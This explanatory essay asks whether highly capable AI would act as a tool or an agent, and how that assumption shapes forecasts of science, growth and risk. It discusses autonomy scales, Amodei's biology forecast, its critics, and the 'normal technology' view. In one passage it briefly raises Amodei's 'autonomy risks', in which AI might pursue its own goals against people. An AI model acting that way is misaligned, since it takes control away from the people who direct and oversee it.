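# Tool or agent: what an AI able to do nearly every human task would be used for, and how the answer changes forecasts

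## What "tool" and "agent" mean for an AI that can do nearly every human task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly every cognitive task a person can, including planning and managing. Researchers disagree about when such a system will arrive and, less openly, about what people would do with it. Some expect it to run the work. In a laboratory, for example, it would choose the experiments, carry them out and decide what to try next. Others expect it to spread as earlier technologies did, with people choosing the aims and keeping the power to stop it. A third group wants developers to build very capable AI without agency, as Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012.

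Forecasts of scientific progress, economic growth and danger differ widely, partly because they rest on different assumptions about how people would use an AI that can do nearly every human task. People usually argue about this using the words "tool" and "agent", but both words mix up how much of the work the AI does with who directs it.

### What the definitions already assume

The definition of AGI above concerns only ability, but other definitions include how the system is used. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine definitions of AGI. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...".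 A system that matched every professional but waited for instructions at each step would be AGI under Legg and Goertzel's definition, but arguably not under OpenAI's.

Morris and colleagues count a system as AGI if it can do the tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone uses it, since law, ethics and custom can all keep a capable system out of use. They don't require a robot body, but they do require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) continues this work with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) asks whether AGI has to be "agentic" at all, though it measures progress with a score defined for an agent.

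If AGI includes the ability to plan and manage, then any AGI has the skill to run a project. Calling one a "tool" must therefore describe what people let it do or how its developers shaped it.

In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and instead describes "powerful AI" with six properties. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has every interface of a person who works at a screen, which it can use to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and does them "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification where necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. It runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The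 copies can work independently or together.

Autonomy is how far a system works without a person's instruction or approval. The AI needs autonomy to handle long tasks as an employee would, and its copies need it to work independently. To use its interfaces and control robots, the AI only needs to be able to act, and a person could still approve every command, although directing experiments is already a manager's job. Raw intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Strictly, the number and speed of the copies don't either, but no human staff could approve each step of that much work at that pace, so an owner who insisted on approval would lose much of the speed.

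Anyone who forecasts from this definition has therefore already answered much of the tool-or-agent question. But, as with an employee, the person who assigns the week-long task still chooses its goal, and the definition doesn't specify who that person is or how much is left for them to choose.

### Scope and direction in one laboratory

An analysis tool is an AI that carries out a step a person has chosen, such as a prediction or a data analysis, and returns the result. An agent is an AI that receives a goal, plans the steps, acts, and changes the plan based on the results. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition of an agent. They point out that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI says its agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is mostly about who does the work. Anthropic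 describes language models that control how they accomplish the task, which is about who decides how the work is done.

It helps to distinguish scope from direction. Scope is how many steps of a piece of work the AI performs. Direction is the power to choose the goals and the next step, and to stop the work.

In a laboratory looking for a drug, for example, staff must choose a target (the protein or process in the body that the drug should affect), form a hypothesis about what would affect it, design an experiment, do the bench work, analyse the results, and decide what comes next. Scope and direction can combine here in four ways.

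In the familiar arrangement, an AI does a narrow task under human direction. The scientists make every choice, and the AI predicts the shape of a protein or sorts the measurements. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which researchers used AlphaFold-Multimer, a program that predicts how proteins fit together, to study a little-understood protein called DONSON. The predictions led them to a hypothesis about its functions.

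When an AI has wide scope under human direction, it forms the hypotheses, designs the experiments, drives the robots and analyses the results. The scientists choose the target, review each round, and can redirect or halt the project. They keep nearly all the power even though the AI does nearly all the labour. The "self-driving laboratory" that Gao and colleagues describe gives the AI a little more control. AI agents run the whole cycle under the broad direction of scientists, and nobody oversees the individual steps. Scientists can therefore hand over part of the direction, because they still choose the goal but no longer choose each next step.

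An AI can direct a project even when the scope of its own work is narrow. If it decides only what comes next and people do everything else, it runs the project while doing a small part of the labour.

Finally, the AI may both direct the project and do most of the work, through robots or staff. This is close to Amodei's description of AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than a method of data analysis, though how closely it fits that description depends on who chose the disease.

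A person who calls AI a tool may mean that its scope is narrow, as in the first laboratory, or that humans direct it, as in the second. Two people who use the word in these different senses can argue without disagreeing about anything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that AI companies are close to fully handing over to AI the execution of work within AI research and development, including most of the research code. This claim is about scope and leaves open who chooses the research goals.

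Even writers who speak of autonomous agents often assume that people set the goals. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) distinguishes AI as tool, partner and autonomous agent by how much the AI shapes the task. At the agent level, humans still provide the high-level goals, constraints or criteria for success.

### Two scales of autonomy

Two much-discussed scales divide the range between tool and agent into levels. Morris and colleagues name the levels after the AI's role, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name them after the role left to the user.

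| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: the human does everything | (no such level) |
| 1 | Tool: the human fully controls the task, the AI automates mundane parts | Operator: the user plans and drives, the agent helps on demand |
| 2 | Consultant: the AI has a substantive role, but only when a human calls on it | Collaborator: both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
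| 3 | Collaborator: human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Consultant: the agent plans and works for long stretches, the user gives feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Expert: the AI drives, the human guides or does sub-tasks | Approver |
| 5 | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous | Observer |

The two scales use the word "consultant" for opposite roles. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that assists while a human is in charge, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the human once the agent has taken over the planning.

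The drug laboratory also shows a weakness in the first scale. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of level 4, where the AI drives the interaction. Gao and colleagues class the use of AlphaFold-Multimer on DONSON as level 0 on their own biomedical scale, because the scientists formed the hypothesis and used the model as a tool. In terms of scope and direction, Gao and colleagues' classification is better, because a program can outperform every human expert at predicting structures without directing anything. The level 4 label seems to be based on the program's skill.

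Both groups nevertheless treat autonomy as partly a choice. Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people will use. Even once fully self-driving cars exist, they argue, people will still have reasons to drive by hand, such as to teach a learner, to hold a driving test, for pleasure, or because the sensors have failed. Similarly, a developer could build an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously, or could allow it more autonomy in one setting than in another. Morris and colleagues think full autonomy is likely only with systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across most cognitive tasks. Their definition of level 5 also requires that the system act as people intend without continuous oversight and know when to consult them. A system that met neither requirement would not qualify for level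 5, even if it ran unsupervised.

Feng and colleagues go further in separating an agent's autonomy from its ability. They imagine asking one agent, with a fixed model and fixed software, to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user opens the browser and decides what to read, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user rewrites it, and they divide the work. At level 3, the agent plans and works through the literature, and the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. The agent's ability is the same at each level. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, and a weak one can run unsupervised if the job is simple enough.

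So capability makes autonomy possible, at least for hard tasks, but somebody still has to grant it. A firm whose competitors let their agents run overnight may not feel free to wait for human approval. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about this competitive pressure, which neither scale includes.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the AI reads a laboratory's results each evening and tells the staff which experiments to run in the morning, but does no physical work itself. Amodei counts this as running research. His virtual biologist may control robots or simply tell people what to do, as a principal investigator (the scientist who heads a research group) does with graduate students. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), which grades the autonomy of chemistry laboratories, appears to give this arrangement its lowest grade,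 "advisory", in which the system proposes and a human selects and carries out every action. A plan written by a language model is not enough by itself to earn the highest grade.

Both can be right, depending on what "selects" means in practice. If the staff weigh the AI's proposals against their own ideas and often choose something else, they direct the project and the AI advises them. If they run whatever it proposes, the AI directs the project and they carry it out. The evidence would be how often the staff overruled the AI's proposals and whether they understood them well enough to do so, which a description of the software wouldn't show. Staff who may refuse a proposal but aren't competent to judge it still formally direct the project, but they have little real control over it.

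Suppose, by contrast, that a robotic line follows a fixed script to move liquids, heat samples and log readings all night. It acts in the physical world without a user, so it could count as highly autonomous by the definition of Feng and colleagues. Their own example is a program that can call only a calculator but processes large volumes of sums unsupervised. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and the calculator program has little agency. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts scripted automation at level 0, describing it as something that succeeds on its script but fails when conditions change slightly. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents higher as user input and developer-written code decrease. The robotic line needs no user input, but its developers wrote every move.

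It is not an agent in the sense used here, since it cannot change its plan when the results come in. Whoever wrote the script directs it. The AI that only gives instructions can still run a project, while this system can move things all night without making any decisions, so physical action is a poor test of agency. The better test is who picks the next step once the last result is known.

### All tasks, and all occupations

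Some survey evidence suggests that AI researchers distinguish between doing tasks and running work, though it is hard to interpret. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed them since 2016 with nearly unchanged questions. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimate when every occupation could become fully automatable. The years below are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

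| Survey round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also describes. The last round appeared only in September 2026, and a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its results from 1,580 respondents.

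The gap between the task and occupation forecasts should not exist, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions (1,714 on tasks and 774 on occupations in 2023), so no respondent necessarily gave contradictory answers, but a gap of more than half a century in all four rounds is hard to explain by chance differences between the two groups.

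Wording may explain part of the gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, calls the two questions logically similar and notes that the one about occupations emphasised the consequences for employment. That emphasis may lead respondents to think about when employers would replace people, although the question was when they could. Small changes in a question's form also affect the answers. In 2023, researchers who estimated the probability for given years arrived at later dates than those who estimated the year for given probabilities. According to Portfolio, the team behind the latest round does not know why the gap is so large but thinks the different definitions and framings may contribute.

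Alternatively, "occupation" may make respondents think of parts of a job that no list of tasks contains, such as deciding what to do next and answering for the result. They would then be predicting that machines will do the tasks long before they can take over the whole job. This would explain the numbers, but respondents may also simply have been confused. The answers to the two questions differ far less at the early end of the forecasts, where the 10% dates in the 2023 round are 2027 and 2037.

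The latest dates also deserve less weight because of the survey's age and who answered it. In December 2024, about one in ten of the invited researchers responded, and the authors believe staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented.

### Where the assumption enters a forecast

A forecast of AI's impact links a level of capability to an effect, such as faster science, higher growth or more harm. In *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) ask whether people disagree mainly about capability or about how it leads to effects. More than half of Anthropic staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of what they do now, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. So on unemployment, the two groups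 seem to disagree more about capability than about its effects. But the share of a job that AI can do measures only the scope of its work, so people who agree on that share can still disagree about who would direct the work.

Whether a forecast treats AI as a tool or an agent affects how much it expects science to speed up, because it changes how many steps the AI takes over and how long the wait is between them. An AI that only analyses data leaves the other five steps of the drug laboratory at their old pace. If the AI also chooses the next experiment, the work no longer waits for a human decision, only for cells to grow and trials to run. Amodei treats AI as additional researchers when he suggests that the major discoveries in biology could come ten or more times as fast.

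Whether an economic forecast treats AI as a tool or an agent depends on two assumptions, about whether AI can plan and manage and whether firms will hand those tasks over to it. The definition of AGI settles only the first. Morris and colleagues observe that a system able to do valuable work may never produce that value, for legal, ethical or social reasons.

Whether a forecaster assumes AI will be a tool or an agent affects which dangers the forecast includes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines powerful AI as a country of geniuses and sorts the risks into five categories. Under "autonomy risks", he asks what the country's goals are and whether it might act against people. For two other categories, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power, he assumes that it obeys whoever commands it. A forecaster who expects AI to stay under human direction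 can give little weight to autonomy risks but should still worry about misuse, since a terrorist or dictator would want an obedient system. Economic disruption, his fourth category, requires only that AI can do a wide range of work, so people could lose their jobs to AI even if humans directed all of it.

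## The case that AI would run research and not only analyse its data

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed AI without agency nine years earlier, described a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. He thought such AI could bring explosive progress even if it didn't match people at everything, because, unlike a scientist, a program that has ideas can be copied.

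Three years later, Amodei made a similar case for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. His list of possible results includes the end of most cancer, reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan. He admits that the list will prove wrong in its details, but readers can check each step of the argument behind his forecast.

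### From data analysis to a virtual biologist

Amodei starts from a common doubt among biologists. They say AI can analyse their data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality, so poor data will still give poor results. The doubt has some historical support, since mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have applied their skills to biology for 30 years and, as Amodei agrees, have done well without transforming it.

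He replies that the doubt assumes AI will only analyse data. He says powerful AI would be a virtual biologist, able to "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". Improving upon the work means inventing new methods, and the rest of his argument depends mostly on AI being able to do that.

Amodei writes that biology has about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He gives no count to support either figure. Most of his examples are ways of measuring living things or intervening in them, such as CRISPR (a technique for editing genes), cheap genome sequencing, optogenetics (which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it) and CAR-T therapy (which reprograms immune cells to attack a cancer). He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques above new discoveries and new ideas as sources of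 progress.

Amodei then borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, more or better thinking speeds up some tasks a great deal and others hardly at all. He calls this gain the returns to intelligence. He believes the returns are high for major discoveries, and that the rate of discovery could rise tenfold or more if biology had many more talented, creative researchers.

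His conclusion that biology as a whole would speed up tenfold also depends on his claim that nearly everything else in the field follows from these discoveries. If the discoveries accounted for half of progress and the other half kept its old pace, overall progress would be only 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress instead of 100.

### Does talent limit discovery?

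Amodei supports his claim that returns to intelligence are high with three observations about past discoveries. One is that a tiny number of researchers made these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign of skill rather than random search. If discovery were a random search, lengthy experiments would probably limit its pace.

Repeated success does rule out a lottery in which every laboratory has an equal chance. If fifty major discoveries fell at random among 10,000 laboratories, the chance that at least one laboratory would make two or more would be about 12%. But if only 200 laboratories had the money, equipment and staff to make such discoveries, about six pairs of discoveries would share a laboratory by luck alone. Success also attracts grants and good students, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, so a first discovery makes a second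 more likely even if the discoverer is no cleverer than the competition.

The difference matters because AI companies can copy talent far more easily than laboratories. A fair test would compare researchers with similar resources. Amodei cites no such comparison, so his observation is consistent with high returns to intelligence but does not establish them.

He also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The history supports his argument less than this suggests. In 1987 a group in Osaka noticed odd repeats in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*, but nobody knew what they were for. Researchers did not report until 2005 that the stretches between such repeats matched viral DNA. They could see the match because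 others had by then sequenced enough viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the repeats belonged to an immune system, and in 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed how to program one of its proteins to cut a chosen piece of DNA.

The step from a known immune system to an editing tool took about five years. For most of the other twenty years, biologists lacked a fact as well as an idea. A brilliant researcher in 1990 might have guessed that the repeats deserved attention and designed experiments to explain them, but could not have explained them by rereading the literature alone. If anything, the case favours an AI that can run experiments over one that only reads.

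Amodei adds that discoveries are often delayed for years because the scientific community won't support them, as happened with mRNA vaccines. These delays come from poor judgement about what to fund, so more researchers would not fix the problem, and neither would a cleverer researcher who still had to persuade the same committees. An AI that directed its own laboratory could pursue such ideas without the committees' approval, but somebody would first have to give it a laboratory.

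Amodei also observes that successful projects are often small and improvised, and that nobody thought them promising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. But this leaves out the failures. If small projects far outnumber large ones, most successes will be small even if each large project is more likely to succeed. Small projects also build on large ones. Cheap genome sequencing, which is on his own list, followed a 15-year plan by two US government agencies to map the human genome.

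All three observations concern scientists working with roughly today's ratio of researchers to laboratories. Powerful AI would add millions of researchers but, at first, no laboratories. In Amodei's own analogy, this is when more pilots help least. His evidence makes it plausible that better thinking would speed up discovery, but the factor of ten is his guess, as he acknowledges.

### How tenfold becomes a century

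Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. He expects them to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around some of them.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples | What more intelligence might change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones | New methods could replace some animal experiments with work on cells |
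| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | AI could help build the instrument that collects the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow so fast in a chaotic system that prediction soon fails | Very little in a truly chaotic system, though better tools can make biology less opaque |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | AI could help reform trials, within the law and ethical limits |
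| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

In biology, he thinks the first three are the main obstacles and that human constraints come later, when a treatment reaches clinical trials. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives more weight to human imperfections and to institutional and legal constraints.

At ten times the normal rate, the forecast is 50 years of progress in five years and 100 in ten. Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which averages at least 100 years of progress per year.

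The longest chain of experiments in a research project limits how quickly AI could finish it. Suppose a therapy requires eight rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting three months and designed using the results of the last. The work takes two years whether one AI plans it or a million do. But a million AIs could run a thousand such programmes at once, so far more work would be finished in those two years. Amodei adds in a footnote that AI might learn more from each round. If four rounds were enough, the therapy would take one year. Parallel work and better-chosen experiments therefore allow a great deal of progress per decade, but each project would still take at least as long as the rounds that must be done in sequence.

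Discoveries can also depend on one another. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. This is more plausible for the next ten discoveries than for the next hundred, because later work tends to use earlier tools, as CRISPR research used sequencing. If a century of biology contained a chain of twenty discoveries, each dependent on the last and needing at least a year of experiments, ten years would be enough for at most half of them. Amodei doesn't estimate how long such chains are, and his upper figure of 100 years is sensitive to their length.

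### What remains if the AI only analyses data

If AI only analysed data, progress would be too slow to match this forecast. People develop new microscopes and gene editors by building things and trying them out, and if they kept doing that at their old pace, major discoveries would still arrive about once a year. If better analysis helped them choose what to try and so doubled the rate, ten years would bring 20 years of progress, a fifth of Amodei's upper figure.

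However, an analysis can occasionally be the major discovery itself. Amodei says AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaProteo are perhaps the most powerful existing examples of AI transforming biology. He treats such programs as a proof of principle from a narrow domain, but his best evidence for what AI can do in biology still comes from analysis tools.

An AI that only analyses data, and doesn't direct research, may also be very valuable at an expensive step. In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Abhishaike Mahajan argues that drug developers rarely lack ideas, and that the problem is the enormous cost of testing each one. His employer, Noetik, uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and he would like to bring this down to 70%, which would raise the number of successes sixfold, from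 5 in 100 to 30. This is still a company's hope, and Mahajan says it isn't obvious that this kind of work has produced results yet.

An AI that reads the literature and proposes hypotheses would fall between the analysis tool and the virtual biologist. Amodei suspects that scientists could make hundreds more discoveries if they were better at connecting what biologists already know. An AI could make those connections while people still ran the laboratory and made all its decisions.

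Human direction might add little delay in fields where experiments are slow. If a mouse experiment lasts three months, waiting a day for a scientist to approve the next one adds about 1%. The difficulty would be directing many programmes at once. Amodei's forecast requires AI to do most of the work and choose many of the next steps, but not to choose which diseases to cure.

### Data, instruments and animals

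In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a late 2024 reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty shares Amodei's ambition but thinks many of the obstacles are physical. Biologists still can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, so they have to try it. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions. Most methods capture a cell at one moment and miss how it changes. McCarty therefore doubts that biology has enough good data to use a superintelligence to its full potential.

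In the summer of 2026 the AI news site Transformer put similar doubts to people who work in the field. Its article notes that AlphaFold's developers had a huge, clean collection of known protein structures, a well-defined output and established ways to check the answers. Nothing comparable exists for cancer, which covers more than 200 diseases. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe writes that researchers in his field have piles of data but don't know how to clean and categorise them, or whether anyone can. Martin Borch Jensen, chief scientific officer of Gordian Biotechnology, expects AI to stall on questions that require data nobody can collect at scale.

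Amodei had already conceded that biology lacks clear data, but he argues that a virtual biologist would design the experiments and invent the measurements to supply it. Mahajan gives a small example of how better AI can ease such a shortage. The drug company Recursion used to stain cells with dyes before photographing them, which usually meant killing them first. It stopped after finding that its models did just as well without the dyes, and it can now follow living cells for weeks. But these cells are outside the body, and people rather than AI made the change.

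Instruments and bench work are harder to bypass. McCarty notes that copying a gene and inserting it into cells can take a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. He also quotes Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organisation FutureHouse and whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To replace the staff, a robot would have to notice an oily film without being told to look for one. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research and that engineers cannot yet build anything like the human hand.

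Amodei's virtual biologist doesn't need robots because it can tell people which experiments to run. This answers the objection about whether AI could run research but not the one about speed, because progress would still depend on how fast people could do the lab work. A tenfold speed-up would require ten times as many people doing it, or experiments that each achieved ten times as much. Some improvement in what each experiment achieves is clearly possible. McCarty himself suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in under 10, but researchers who study human disease have no such substitute for human cells.

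Results from animal experiments can take years. Kimmel, who studies ageing, sees no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell models, animal models or even simulations that predict more accurately what will happen in people. But developers would have to train and check a simulation against the course of a disease in living bodies, so the slow measurements would have to come first.

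Old data may shorten that wait. Mahajan describes how a company, Artera AI, used only samples left over from other companies' trials to develop a test that predicts which prostate cancer patients will respond to a hormone-blocking therapy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the test. This may be harder in other fields, because trial organisers often measure one or two things in a sample and then discard it or store it where outsiders can't easily get it. How soon Amodei's simulations could work depends heavily on how much of the necessary evidence is already in storage.

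### Clinical trials

Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need many patients to distinguish the benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. If a very effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, researchers could easily make a few attempts in 5 to 10 years.

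He later guessed, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that trials would shorten to one year as AI became better at designing drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials more plentiful, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo points out that a better drug doesn't speed up recruitment or make patients' illness progress sooner.

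Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is her main example. Researchers have an unusually reliable rat model of the disease, and 83.7% of large final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

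This shows that good odds of success don't make a trial short. It is a weaker reply to Amodei's point about effect size, because a drug that prevented nearly all fractures could be shown to work sooner than one that was slightly better than existing treatment. But even with a perfect drug, researchers must wait until enough patients in the comparison group break a bone, and side effects may take years to appear. The extreme case is ageing, where Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet being able to know it. Decades could pass between finding a cure and showing that it works, and his forecast is much stronger for finding cures than for showing that they work.

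Teslo also thinks Amodei has the order wrong, because AI needs data from people before it can design drugs that almost always work, and those data come mostly from small early trials. She wants more of these trials and wants them to start faster. Australia lets most of them begin once an ethics committee approves, and people in the industry told her that patients there get their first doses about twice as fast as in the United States.

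In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei repeats that larger effects will allow smaller trials. He adds that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace some slow steps, such as testing for toxicity in several animal species, finding the right dose and recruiting patients for a comparison group. He also hopes AI will help develop surrogate endpoints, which are early biological signs that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit.

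Teslo also wants better surrogate endpoints, but doubts that a lack of intelligence is delaying them. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis. She blames the delay on trial data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for something every competitor could use, and a slow and opaque approval process. AI could quickly do the statistics for the next surrogate endpoint, but it could not make the companies share their data.

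### What Amodei has changed since 2024

Amodei's picture of the virtual biologist has stayed the same, and *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of powerful AI almost word for word. But he now gives regulation a larger place in the argument. In 2024 he judged that radical change was possible in 5 to 10 years despite delays in trials. By June 2026 he was warning that drug candidates typically spend 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline and that, without reform, AI will "simply jam or overload this system". The compressed century therefore depends partly on governments acting in time, which more intelligence cannot guarantee.

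He also seems to expect more than he did in 2024 from AI that builds better AI. In a footnote that year, he predicted that this would matter less than people imagine, because other factors would limit what the smarter systems could do. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that his essay was too cautious and saw no reason for AI to stop at slightly above the best humans. One suggested that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. In the June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that AI's ability to build better AI "may supercharge" economic growth, but he doesn't revise his forecast for biology.

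Later that summer he wrote on social media that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. According to Transformer, no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market. The forecast could still be right, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, which in June Amodei still placed a year or two away. For the same reason, nobody has yet observed the tenfold rate it depends on.

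## The case that even very capable AI stays a technology under human direction

Amodei's forecast for biology depends on AI that does most of the work and chooses many of the next steps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to do more and more of the work while people and organisations stay in charge of it. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades.

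"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI a tool in the sense that people direct it. The paper sets no limit on AI's scope and allows that AI might one day automate every task people do now. It uses "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction and advice. This makes the view harder to test, because a society that handed control to AI would be ignoring the paper's advice as well as proving its prediction wrong.

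Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect the effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in their newsletter, partly to correct readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They wrote that neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

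### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades rather than years to change society, because each new method must first pass through four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is expensive |
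| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable, and it learns slowly where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People have to change their habits and learn where the product fails |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, professions and laws have to change, often together |

At the product stage, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But the loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how much driving each round could add. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan in the magazine Asterisk, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguishes two sources of delay: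 developers must wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may also have to go through the loop separately, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why testing takes so long. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued that developers should measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind. They co-wrote a paper on the subject with others, announced by the Berkman Klein Center as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

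Adaptation can take the longest. Factories gained little from electric generators for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Some of these limits have loosened since the essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that social media companies still needed people to write around a million lines of code by hand for their recommendation systems, however good the underlying models became. A critic on the LessWrong forum replies in *AI is not normal technology* (2026) that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that the coding agent Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. If so, the product stage is shorter for software, but a company that builds a sepsis tool in a week instead of a year must still find out how it performs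 on patients.

The same critic argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only very weak evidence about the technology. A change can be slow and still be unlike any before it. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but a weaker one to the claim that AI will stay under human direction. Slow adoption matters to that claim mainly because it gives people time to put controls in place, though they may not use that time.

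The limits on how fast organisations adopt AI also don't apply to attackers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their confidence about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They said their case on misuse rests on society's defences instead.

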